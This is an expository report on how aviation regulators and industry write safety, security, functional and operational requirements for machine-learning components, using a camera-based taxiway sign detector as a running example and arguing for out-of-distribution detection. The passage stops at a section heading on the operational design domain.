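# Requirements for machine-learning components: safety, security, functional and operational requirements, and the case for out-of-distribution detection

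## Learned components and how requirements normally reach a part of a system

A requirement states what a system, or a part of one, has to do, in a way that lets someone check whether it does. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from machine learning, in which developers collect examples and an algorithm fits a mathematical function to them. It usually belongs to a larger system of ordinary hardware and software, and its developers need to know what it must do there, as they would for a pump or a radio. But the established method of passing requirements down to a part assumes that people write the part's instructions. Civil aviation has an unusually explicit version of this method, and its regulators and standards bodies have spent several years working out which elements of it still apply to learned components.

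*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an emergency braking system for aircraft taxiing at an airport. A forward-facing camera sends video to a learned component, which detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas and outputs a yes or no for whether a sign ahead is confirmed. On a yes, a conventional controller triggers an alert in the cockpit, and the crew brake. The design also lets the controller apply the brakes itself, but Pai leaves that function aside. The pilots' own lookout remains the main protection, and the alert is a backup for when they are distracted.

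### Validation and verification

Validating a requirement means checking that it is the right one, while verifying it means checking that the finished part meets it. Under NASA's software engineering handbook, the project manager is responsible for validation, which aims to ensure that the software performs as intended where the customer will use it.

The braking system shows why both checks matter. Suppose the component is required to start detecting signs 85 metres away, the figure in Pai's example. The example also assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (about 15.4 metres per second), a pilot who takes three seconds to react, and braking at up to 6 metres per second squared. The aircraft then rolls about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it stops, which leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, to confirm the sign. An engineer validates the requirement by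 working through this calculation, and verifies that the component meets it by testing the camera on real signs 85 metres away. If some airport allows taxiing at 40 knots, the aircraft needs about 97 metres, so a component that meets its requirement will still produce the warning too late.

### From the aircraft to the line of code

In aviation, requirements pass from the aircraft to its functions, then to systems, and finally to items, which are individual pieces of hardware and software. SAE International's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010), since revised, covers the upper levels of this process, including the validation of requirements and the verification of the design. At the item level, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware.

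A requirement for the braking controller might begin at the level of the aircraft, which must not enter a restricted area unnoticed. The braking system must therefore alert the crew when the aircraft approaches one, so the controller must send an alert signal within a set time of receiving a confirmed detection. A programmer writes the code from that last requirement. Engineers call a requirement passed down to a part in this way an allocated requirement. Derived requirements come from design choices at lower levels and may not trace to any requirement above them. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, wants developers to send derived requirements back to the system engineers and the safety assessment, because someone has to determine whether those choices affect safety at higher levels.

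The scheme depends on traceability, which means that every line of code can be traced to a requirement. A reviewer can then check why any line is there, and a line that traces to no requirement is a candidate for removal. Engineers also derive tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests have run. If no test reaches some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing or the code should not be in the program. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right, so that each level of testing is opposite the level of requirement it checks.

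The worse a failure would be, the more of this work a developer must do. Aviation uses assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Higher levels require developers to meet more objectives and have more of the work checked by people who did not do it. In the braking example, the safety assessment rates a lost or faulty alert as "minor", meaning roughly a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew. That rating normally corresponds to level D.

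A level governs how rigorously a part is developed but sets no limit on how often it may fail. Engineers also set a maximum failure probability for hardware, but Pai explains that the standards deliberately avoid one for software and rely on careful process to remove mistakes. Pai expects regulators to demand both a level and a probability for learned components, which would be a real change in practice.

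### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Developers of the sign detector would begin with a large collection of images in which people have labelled the signs. An algorithm passes the images through a neural network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce the difference. When training stops, the network with its final weights is the model. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, rail and car engineers, explains that data determine how a model behaves, whereas ordinary software follows instructions.

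Developers normally divide the data into three sets. The algorithm fits the weights to the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare candidate models and choose settings, which is unrelated to validating a requirement. They hold back the test set until the end. EASA expects the three sets to be separate and independent, though it might accept some overlap between the test data and the rest for components of low criticality.

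Developers hold data back because a large network can reproduce its training labels almost perfectly and still do badly on a new image. Good performance on inputs that were not used in training is called generalisation, and it is what the airline needs. A model's generalisation error is its expected error on new inputs from the conditions it will face in use. Developers can't measure this error exactly, because they don't have every image the cameras will ever take, so they estimate it from the test set. The less the test images resemble those from real taxiing, the less reliable the estimate is.

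Delseny and colleagues trace the errors of learned models to three sources. The chosen family of functions may contain nothing close enough to the true relation between image and sign. The training data are only a sample, so the function that fits them best may not be the most accurate in the real world. The algorithm may also stop at a solution that is decent but not the best. None of these is the kind of mistake DO-178C was written to catch, because the program may do exactly what the programmer intended.

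The same white paper describes learning algorithms as fundamentally stochastic. Training does involve chance, but the description can mislead if a reader applies it to the finished product. As Pai points out, a model whose weights no longer change is deterministic, so it gives the same answer to the same image every time. If it misses a sign in one image, it will always miss the sign in that image. The uncertainty is in which images it will receive.

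Learned components weaken traceability most. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, list the places where the conventional method fails. The first is the requirement itself, because they argue that intent emerges from training and not from "shall" statements. That seems a little too strong, since Pai writes ordinary "shall" statements for the sign detector, and they can be validated like any others. But nobody writes the lower-level requirements that would describe for a programmer how a white bar on a red ground looks through rain, at an angle, or half behind a fuel truck. Programmers write conventional software from requirements at that level, whereas the detector learns from images instead.

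Engineers also cannot trace requirements to individual weights. A programmer can say which requirement a line of code serves, but nobody can say this of a single weight, because an algorithm set all the weights at once and the network uses great numbers of them together on each image. Tools that show what a given neuron responds to are useful for finding faults, but they would not supply the missing trace links. A trace link records that somebody asked for the behaviour beforehand, which an explanation found after training cannot show.

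Test coverage is less informative for a typical image network than for ordinary code. Ordinary code may run one passage if the aircraft is moving and another if it is not, so it is useful to know that the tests never entered the second. A typical image network has hardly any such branches and computes all its neurons for every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that a single test case can give 100% coverage. A photograph of empty tarmac would be enough, so a certifier can learn almost nothing from the coverage figure about whether the model detects signs.

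Requirements can therefore be traced from the aircraft down to the learned component, but not to the parts inside it. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, accepts that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour, and adds that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. Regulators have responded by extending traceability to data and training, so developers must be able to show which images, preparation steps and training run produced the exact model on the aircraft. This record lets an investigator find where a fault was introduced. It is weaker than tracing code to requirements, because it shows how the model was produced but not that each part of it serves a requirement.

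### The model and the component around it

People often speak of "the AI" in a system as if it were one thing. Aviation texts separate the model from what they call the AI/ML constituent, the learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft, defines the component as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, treated as a single entity for assurance. (EUROCAE is the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment.)

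In the braking system, the model is a neural network that gives a separate answer for each image. Preprocessing turns the video into images of the kind used in training. Postprocessing collects twelve successive answers and confirms a sign only if enough of them are positive, so the component can still detect a sign that the model misses in one or several images. Requirements therefore permit very different error rates for the model, which is judged on each image, and the component, which is judged on each sign.

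The boundary of a learned component is a design decision. Pai adapted the system from an earlier case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, who had placed the confirmation step in the braking controller, leaving only the detector in the learned component. Pai moved the step into the component because Pai considered it inseparable from detecting signs. The aircraft would behave the same either way, but the choice changes the requirement passed down from the system and the team responsible for it.

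### The W-shaped process

The ordinary V has no place for collecting data or training a model, so regulators and industry have added one, turning the V into a W. *CoDANN II* (2021), the second report from a project between EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, reproduces the W diagram from the first report of 2020.

The W begins and ends as the V does, with requirements on the system and the verification of them. In between, for the sign detector, the work would run roughly as follows:

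1. Engineers capture the requirements allocated to the component. EASA names six kinds, from safety to interfaces.
2. They gather, label and prepare images that suit those requirements, and divide them into the three sets.
3. They choose the type of network and the training method, then train the model.
4. They check the trained model against its requirements, using the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
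5. They convert the model into software or hardware that can run on the aircraft, and verify it again there.
6. They check independently that the data and the learning process were sound, and then that the component meets the requirements from step 1.

The second descent, in step 5, is needed because developers train the model on powerful computers with software that an aircraft cannot carry, and small differences in arithmetic or image handling can change the model's answers. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers can confirm the match only by testing the model in place, not by examining the separate items. After poor results at step 4, developers commonly go back to collect more images or to narrow the conditions in which the component is meant to work. The controller, the camera and the other conventional parts go through the usual V in parallel.

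Regulators do not fully agree on how much to rely on such a process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build the model and too little on the resulting model. The FAA would have applicants write requirements on measurable properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, and supply evidence for each. This objection has force because process became accepted for software when people could also read the code, and that safeguard is much weaker for a network. But evaluation cannot replace process, since a test result means little unless developers chose the test images well and kept them out of training, and only a record of the process can show that they did.

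Both sides are starting cautiously. EASA's guidance of March 2024 excludes learned components at levels A and B for now, and does not let developers lower the level of an item inside a learned component. The draft standard goes no higher than level C. SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still listed it as under development. The FAA has agreed a means of compliance for one level D function, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. This was an easier first case because the network's answers can be compared with those of a slower conventional algorithm that does the same job, which is not possible for a task such as recognising a sign in the rain.

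All of this guidance assumes a model that stops changing before it enters service, and the rest of this report considers only such models. The FAA calls them "learned" rather than "learning". The restriction is needed because, if the weights kept changing in use, the model on the aircraft would no longer be the verified one. EASA (2026) has proposed extending its guidance to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error, and took comments on the draft until August. A developer can also freeze a model trained that way, and the question of what to require of it then looks much the same.

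## What a complete set of requirements contains

The W-shaped process begins with capturing requirements. Objective DA-02 of EASA's March 2024 guidance asks developers to capture at least six kinds of requirement for a learned component: safety, information security, functional, operational, "other non-functional" and interface requirements. The guidance is not law, but EASA can invoke it in an individual certification project, so a developer who ignores it takes a risk.

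### The six kinds

Most of these headings would apply equally well to components that don't use machine learning. Functional requirements specify what the component does with its inputs. Interface requirements specify what it exchanges with neighbouring parts, and in what form. Information security requirements cover protection from deliberate interference. EASA gives performance, reliability and resilience as examples of safety requirements. The "other non-functional" heading covers the rest, such as scalability.

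The operational heading is the unusual one. EASA names four things that it must include:

- **ODD monitoring.** The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the component is designed to work, such as a range of taxiing speeds. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is within them.
- **Performance monitoring.** This checks, during service, whether the component still does its job well enough.
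- **Detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.** These are inputs unlike those that the training data represent.
- **Data recording.** This preserves evidence for the developer's engineers and for accident investigators.

The first three catch different problems. Even on a clear day at an ordinary speed, a smeared lens can produce images unlike any in the training set, and a monitor that checks only weather and speed would miss this. OOD detection is of little use when the network fails on an image that looks normal, but performance monitoring may reveal the problem after enough such failures.

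The requirements below illustrate what might go under these headings for the sign detector. None comes from a real specification. The 66 metres in the functional example is the distance the crew needs to react and stop from 30 knots, according to Pai's figures.

| Kind | Illustrative requirement | How engineers might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The component shall miss no more than one sign in N, where the safety assessment sets N. | Statistical test on approaches kept out of training |
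| Information security | The component shall refuse to load any model file that lacks a valid digital signature. | Attempts to load altered files |
| Functional | The component shall confirm a No Entry sign ahead before the aircraft comes within 66 metres of it. | Test runs with real signs at measured distances |
| Operational: ODD monitoring | The component shall send a warning when taxiing speed exceeds 30 knots. | Simulated speed signals |
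| Operational: performance monitoring | The component shall compare the signs it confirms with the airport map and report a mismatch rate above the agreed limit. | Replay of recorded taxi runs with known errors |
| Operational: OOD detection | The component shall raise an alarm when an image is unlike its training data. | Images from smeared, cracked or misaligned cameras |
| Operational: data recording | The component shall store the images and answers from the ten seconds before every alert or alarm. | Inspection of the stored files |
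| Other non-functional | The component shall accept a second camera without new hardware. | Demonstration |
| Interface | The component shall send its yes or no to the braking controller at least ten times a second, in the agreed format. | Bench test with the controller |

One of these requirements is poor as it stands, because "unlike its training data" has no agreed measure, and two engineers could test the same alarm and disagree about whether it passed. A developer can learn from EASA's heading to write a requirement on OOD detection, but not how to write a good one.

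The list has also changed. The first issue of EASA's guidance, from December 2021, already had the six kinds of requirements. Its operational heading covered monitoring and recording but not OOD detection, which EASA added in the draft of the second issue. Both earlier versions put performance, reliability and resilience under the non-functional heading, next to scalability. The final text of 2024 moved them to safety. The move suits learned components, which can give a wrong answer even when nothing has broken and the code has no mistakes. Their error rate is therefore directly a matter of safety, though "non-functional" makes it sound like a matter of comfort or cost.

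### The requirements beside the list

Three other objectives complement DA-02. Under DA-03, EASA asks developers to define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the conditions in which the whole system will operate. DA-04 covers requirements for training and test data, including their origin, accuracy and labelling. DA-05 covers data preparation, both during development and in service. If the training images were sharpened one way and the aircraft's computer sharpens images another way, the network receives inputs that its developers never tested.

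In 2021 EASA placed the data requirements in data management, the stage at which a team collects and labels its images. By 2024 it had moved them earlier, into requirements capture, so a team must state what images it needs before it collects them. A requirement for enough labelled images of signs in rain, for example, partly replaces the low-level requirements that nobody writes.

Developers must then validate all of this under Objective DA-07. EASA considers traditional methods mostly sufficient, but it adds a review of the ODD by experts who integrate the affected system and experts who develop the component. They check the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them, and whether the domain is consistent with the functional requirements. For example, a requirement to detect signs whenever the aircraft taxis would conflict with an ODD that admits only daylight, even though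 each looks sensible on its own.

A conflict like this often begins with a derived requirement. Suppose the data team has very few night images and decides to limit the component to daylight. Nobody at the aircraft level asked for that limit. Objective DA-08 requires the team to document that it has passed the limit up to the system engineers and the safety assessment. Objective DA-09 calls for evidence that someone validated the limit and worked out its effects. The system engineers might pay for more night images, or switch the function off after dark and tell the crew. If the data team kept the limit to itself, pilots would taxi at night wrongly believing they had a backup.

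EASA also wants reviewers to identify which function each derived requirement supports, so that they can assign the requirement the right severity. It expects derived requirements to come from the ODD, the data, input preparation, model selection and training, and conversion to flight hardware. These activities make up most of the development work, so the safety assessment has to continue long after the first requirements are written.

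### Requirements that fit several headings

The six kinds of requirement overlap in practice. In the braking example, the component has about 1.2 seconds to confirm a sign at top speed. That limit is a functional requirement because it is part of what the component does. It is also an interface requirement, because the controller waits for the message, and a safety requirement, because an alert that arrives after the last safe moment to brake is little more useful than no alert. Many software engineers would call any time limit non-functional, and EASA's own lists classed "performance" as non-functional until 2024.

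If the component sends a number for how sure the network is along with its yes or no, that number is better covered by two requirements, because the component could easily meet one and fail the other. The first is an interface requirement on the number's format and range, which matter to the controller's designers. The second is an operational requirement that applies if a monitor uses the number to decide when to raise an alarm. In that case, the number must fall when the network is likely to be wrong. An engineer can check the format in an afternoon, but checking the second requirement takes a statistical study of many right and wrong answers.

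A limit on false alarms concerns even more people. Data scientists treat it as a measure of accuracy, the airline cares because crews brake unnecessarily, and the safety assessor cares because pilots may learn to ignore the alert. The limit also conflicts with the limit on missed signs, because requiring more positive answers out of the twelve before confirming a sign will generally reduce false alarms but increase misses. If different teams are responsible for the two limits, each can improve its own figure by worsening the other's, so one person should be responsible for both.

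A requirement that fits several headings can go under any reasonable one, provided that it appears only once and has an owner, a source and a method of verification. The headings help a project to assign these three things. The owner decides what happens if the requirement proves too expensive. The source shows what to recalculate when something changes. For example, if an airport permits faster taxiing, engineers can trace the time limit back to the stopping distance and correct it. The method of verification determines what evidence will count, and is preferably chosen before anyone has seen the results.

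The headings also help engineers check for omissions, especially of operational requirements. Engineers tend to write functional and interface requirements without prompting, because the rest of the aircraft needs the component's output. But a requirement such as "alert the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area" would not lead an engineer to ask for OOD detection, which is needed because the component is learned. Without an explicit heading, even a careful team could derive the component's requirements from the aircraft's by the usual method and never include OOD detection.

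### Other lists

Delseny and colleagues organise their white paper around eight properties: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Most of these are qualities that make it possible to certify a system, so they do not correspond closely to EASA's six kinds of requirement. None of the eight covers interfaces, security or what the component is supposed to do. DA-02 has no heading for explainability or maintainability. EASA covers explainability elsewhere in the same guidance, but a developer who used DA-02 alone as a checklist could easily overlook the need to retrain the model when airports change their signs.

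The FAA's approach has an advantage over EASA's list because it sets requirements on measurable properties of the trained model, which have to be stated as numbers, whereas a developer could fill all six of EASA's headings with vague sentences. But the FAA's approach covers only the model, so it leaves out message formats, stored records and protection against altered files, which belong to the surrounding component or to the system. The two approaches are compatible, and the FAA's requirements would fit well within EASA's safety and functional headings.

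A third type of list concerns the quality of each requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises the DO-178C criteria: a requirement should be accurate, unambiguous, consistent, verifiable, traceable and suitably detailed, and should introduce no unintended function. Zietsman uses these criteria to promote a separate framework for documents that instruct AI agents, but they also apply to the sign detector. The OOD requirement in the table fails at least two, since it is ambiguous and unverifiable as written.

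### What "complete" can mean

EASA describes the six kinds as a minimum, so a set of requirements can cover all six and still be incomplete. DO-178C has a stricter test for conventional software. As Zietsman explains it, a set is complete when engineers can trace everything in the finished product to a requirement above it and show evidence that the product meets every requirement. The test applies to the whole network of these links, not to a single requirement. The detector fails it because its weights have no such links. Zietsman attributes much of the problem to unpredictable outputs. This is a fair point about chatbots that choose their words partly at random, but a frozen image network is deterministic and still fails the test.

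For a few learned components, people can write down the entire intended behaviour. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied simplified versions of ACAS X, a new family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The designers of ACAS X calculate the best advice in advance for a grid of situations and store it in a table. Such a table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore train small neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

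Because the table gives the right answer for every situation on the grid, Christensen and colleagues could test their networks on all of them, about 2.2 million for horizontal advice and 36 million for vertical advice. The networks reproduced 99.65% and 97.77% of the answers on average, respectively. The researchers put the situations that the networks got wrong into a separate lookup table, which the system checks before using the network. The combined system, called a Safety Net, therefore matches the original table at every grid point, so engineers don't need to estimate its accuracy on the grid from a sample.

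Even this is not a complete set of requirements. Real aircraft are seldom exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds to the nearest one, and the guarantee does not cover the rounding. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the full standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. The table covers every situation at that one speed but no other speeds. A developer would still need requirements for detecting speeds outside the table and for what should happen then.

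The sign detector has no such table. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256<sup>10,000</sup> forms. The developers chose machine learning because people can label a large sample of the images that matter but cannot write a rule that labels all of them correctly.

Regulators and industry have responded by trying to define the operating conditions completely. Zietsman describes the draft industry standard, ED-324, as a shift from complete requirements to a complete ODD. A team would then check whether its list of conditions covers everything the aircraft will meet, and whether the evidence covers the whole list. This is more manageable, but the team must first define the ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA makes these domains central but gives developers no further guidance on how to define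 them, and it proposes its own method. Expert review helps, but experts can list only the conditions that occur to them. They will think of fog and low sun but may miss a sign reflected in the polished side of a fuel truck.

The four operational requirements offer a way to deal with what the experts forget. A set of requirements can count as complete in practice if at least one requirement applies to each input the component might receive. For inputs within the ODD that resemble the training data, the requirement is a limit on the error rate. For all other inputs, the requirement is to detect them and switch to a fallback, meaning whatever the system does when it cannot rely on the component. This second requirement is needed to cover inputs that the writers of the requirements did not foresee.

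A requirement to "raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar" is easy to write, and it could make a careless set of requirements look complete even if the detector misses half of what it should catch. The requirement therefore needs limits on missed cases and false alarms, and the safety assessment has to account for the inputs the detector misses. These limits are difficult to set because nobody can collect a representative sample of unexpected inputs. Still, it is better to record the gap in detection, estimate its size and make someone responsible for it than to leave it unrecorded.

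### Where the rules stand

The March 2024 list remains the best reference for a developer in December 2026, although EASA has drafted a successor. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. It is the last such paper in the agency's current plan. EASA says the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge, and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Operational requirements become more important in that last case, because developers can no longer simply rely on an attentive pilot as the fallback.

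The draft rearranges many of the objectives. In August, Christensen and colleagues traced several that concern training and verifying models. One keeps almost the same wording under a new number. Another, on how well a model generalises, is split in two, so that developers would give a theoretical argument beforehand and check the trained model afterwards. The objectives on confirming that verification is complete move into the group that contains requirements capture. A developer who cites objectives by number should therefore state which issue the numbers come from.

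The industry standard, ED-324, has missed its June target. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The working group's web page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate report on information security by the same date. The standard's supporting explanations and use cases are due in June 2027, so early users may be without worked examples for some months.

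Binding European rules are further off. On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, which is the formal first draft of a rule change. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation and a plan for a second notice in 2026 to adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as moving toward such domain-specific requirements.

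EASA wrote the notice in response to the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

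Most of the Act's duties do not bind aircraft makers directly. Instead, the Union must take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes aviation rules. That section includes the articles on accuracy and logs, but not the duty to monitor after sale, which is elsewhere in the Act. The Act does not mention OOD detection. EASA's list is therefore more specific than the Act on the points where learned components differ most from ordinary ones.

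The law also leaves others to define the measurements. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a legal duty of robustness is workable only once someone specifies test suites, fault models and acceptance criteria for it. For the sign detector, that means deciding which kinds of rain, glare and lens damage to test, and how many missed signs to accept in each.

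## Functional requirements, the operating domain and the data

The sign detector's main functional requirement is to confirm a No Entry sign before the aircraft comes within 66 metres of it. The developers cannot refine this requirement into rules about pixels, so they need another way to specify what counts as a sign.

Car engineers have the same problem when they try to specify what counts as a pedestrian. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked which software requirements of ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, could apply to a learned component. The standard assumes that engineers can specify a component's safety requirements completely. But people seem to grasp a category like "pedestrian" partly through examples, and no list of rules captures it. To estimate the effect of this gap, they scored the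 standard's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly it recommends each. Without a specification, about half of the methods are unusable, even if engineers can read the implementation. A specification is worth having even for a network that nobody can interpret, because 97% of the testing methods then still apply, though only about a quarter of the verification methods do.

Salay and Czarnecki would also require developers to justify using machine learning, and to use ordinary software wherever it can acceptably meet a safety requirement. A programmer can write code that uses radar or laser sensors to detect any obstacle within 10 metres, but not code that detects every pedestrian. Sometimes detecting obstacles is enough, since a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians.

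This test is fair for the sign detector. Satellite positioning and an airport map might locate restricted areas without a camera, so the developer would have to show that maps go out of date or that the position is not accurate enough. The collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues studied would meet the test only because it includes the word "acceptably", since the complete table of advice is too large for the flight computer.

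For components that pass the test, engineers have tried to fill the gap with partial rules, measurements of human performance and the data themselves.

### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and add requirements on the data set. A partial specification is a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy, but it may not determine the correct output for every input, unlike a complete specification, which allows exactly one output for each legal input.

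Some constraints are necessary or sufficient conditions on the object. Being less than 8 feet tall is a necessary condition for a pedestrian, so the component should reject anything taller. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is sufficient but not necessary, since a person in a wheelchair is also a pedestrian.

Ordinary software can check the sign detector's output during service against a necessary condition from physics. Signs do not move, so a sign's image must become about 29% wider as the aircraft rolls from 85 metres away to 66. If a red patch stays the same size over that distance, it is not a sign at the assumed position.

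Other constraints are invariances, which require the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. If *F* is the component and *g* is the change, then *F*(*g*(*x*)) should equal *F*(*x*) for every image *x*. Invariances let engineers turn one photograph into many tests without new labels, though each invariance needs checking against the task. A mirrored No Entry sign is still a No Entry sign, but a quarter turn makes the white bar vertical and produces a sign that does not exist. EASA mentions both flipping and rotation as ways to enlarge a data set, and an engineer who applied large rotations without this check would train the detector on wrong examples.

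Invariances also need limits. One of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is that shifting the contents of an image one pixel to the right should not change whether the component detects a pedestrian. Taken literally, this rule is too strong, because applying it repeatedly would require the component to detect a pedestrian who has been shifted out of the frame. Adding snow raises the same problem, since enough snow hides the pedestrian completely.

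Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge what they call the grounding problem. Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian relies on "leg", "arm" and "head", which nobody can define in pixels either. They suggest notations closer to images, such as a model of the body as a set of connected parts. These are easier to interpret, but developers still have to train them partly from examples.

A more basic weakness is that a detector that always outputs "no" satisfies every necessary condition and every invariance. Only a sufficient condition rules it out, and sufficient conditions are the most affected by the grounding problem. A partial specification is therefore a supplement that can help developers choose a type of network, generate test images, guide training and catch implausible outputs in service, but it cannot guarantee that the detector finds signs.

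### Requirements based on human performance

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set the missing limit on invariances by testing people. Their principle is that a change to an image that does not affect a human's decision should not affect the component's decision either. They turned this into two requirements. The first is that the component must be at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals. The second is that it must give the same answer on changed images as on the originals as often as it does when the change is almost invisible. Engineers can check the second requirement on unlabelled images.

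Hu and colleagues first needed a scale for visual change that works for frost, blur and brightness alike. They used 1 − VIF, where visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing measure that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives the change. On this scale, 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss. Changes that people cannot notice, or that improve the picture, count as 0. Image editor settings are unsuitable as a scale because the same increase in brightness can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one harder to read.

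About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, chosen with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. For each kind they made 1,000 pairs of original and changed images. Five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 judgements on the main set of photographs, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the judgements by the amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find where people began to do significantly worse. For frost, people kept their accuracy up to a visual change of 0.84 and their consistency up to 0.91. They tolerated defocus blur almost to the end of the scale, with an accuracy limit of 0.98, but colour shifts only up to 0.48.

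None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 99.57% to 99.07% with frost. Several networks reached the required consistency on average, but not by enough to meet the requirement with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. The two requirements also revealed different problems, since the ImageNet network with the highest accuracy under random noise ranked fifth of six for consistency.

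*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 14 kinds of damage, 16 categories of object and 7,718 participants. No network matched people over the whole range from slight damage to total loss, and the few that beat people at particular levels did so by small margins. Networks have improved since, so the ranking is now less useful to a developer than the finding that people coped about equally well with several kinds of noise, whereas the networks reacted differently to each. A developer could therefore measure people on one kind of noise and reuse the limit for similar kinds, but would still have to test the network on all of them.

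The method would give the sign detector a justified number for how much frost or blur it must tolerate, which it now lacks. Finding that number would require a new experiment, because Hu and colleagues say that limits carry over only to new images from the same source. The accuracy limit for frost, for example, was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on CIFAR-10. The experiment need not take long, since 5,000 judgements of a fifth of a second add up to under 17 minutes of viewing for each kind of change. A harder problem is that the measure of visual change works for noise, blur and colour but not for geometry, so it cannot be used for a sign seen at an angle.

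The requirements are also relative, so a network can pass with low accuracy. In one of Hu and colleagues' worked examples, a network passes after getting a third of the original images and a third of the changed ones right. A developer would have to add an absolute limit on errors, which belongs with the safety requirements. The principle also sets no requirement for conditions in which people fail. In thick fog, when the pilots cannot see the sign and would most like a backup, a component that also misses it would comply.

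### The data set as a specification

If people can recognise signs but not define them, their labelled examples might serve as the definition. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* that data could count as detailed requirements for a learned component. The idea has some appeal because each labelled image pairs an input with the output that somebody wants, and the training algorithm works from the images much as a programmer works from low-level requirements. Mattioli and colleagues extend the idea to the model's structure and parameters, which goes too far. The parameters are the product of training, so they cannot also be the requirements that product has to meet.

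Salay and Czarnecki reject the use of a training set as a substitute for a specification. A training set contains a finite number of cases, while a specification covers every input of a certain kind, including those nobody has recorded. Dangerous cases are often rare, so the data may contain few of them. Checking the model against its training data does not verify it either, because the model was fitted to that data.

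Their other objection is that a network can learn incidental details. Suppose most pictures with signs came from one airport in dry weather, and most pictures without signs came from another in the rain. The rule "wet tarmac means no sign" would then fit the data nearly as well as any rule about white bars on red. A detector that learned this unintended rule could fail on every rainy day, but if the data set were the requirement, an engineer would have no grounds for calling that behaviour a fault.

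A data set is therefore closer to source code than to a requirement. It largely determines the behaviour, and somebody has to check it against a statement of what it should contain. That statement includes the instructions that tell the people labelling the images whether to mark a sign that is half hidden behind a truck, a sign seen from the back, or a reflection of a sign in a window. EASA expects the developer to write, refine and review such instructions. For the sign detector, they are probably the closest equivalent of the low-level requirements that the usual method would produce. A reviewer can read ten pages of labelling rules and object to one of them, which is hardly possible with 100,000 images.

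Mattioli and colleagues' practical advice is more moderate than their suggestion about data. They want every requirement passed from the system to the component to lead to a requirement on the model, a requirement on the data, or both, and they want the two kinds to be consistent. If the detector must work in rain, for example, the model requirement would set its detection rate in rain and the data requirement would specify images taken in rain. To write such pairs for all the conditions that matter, developers need an agreed list of those conditions.

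### The operational domain and the operational design domain

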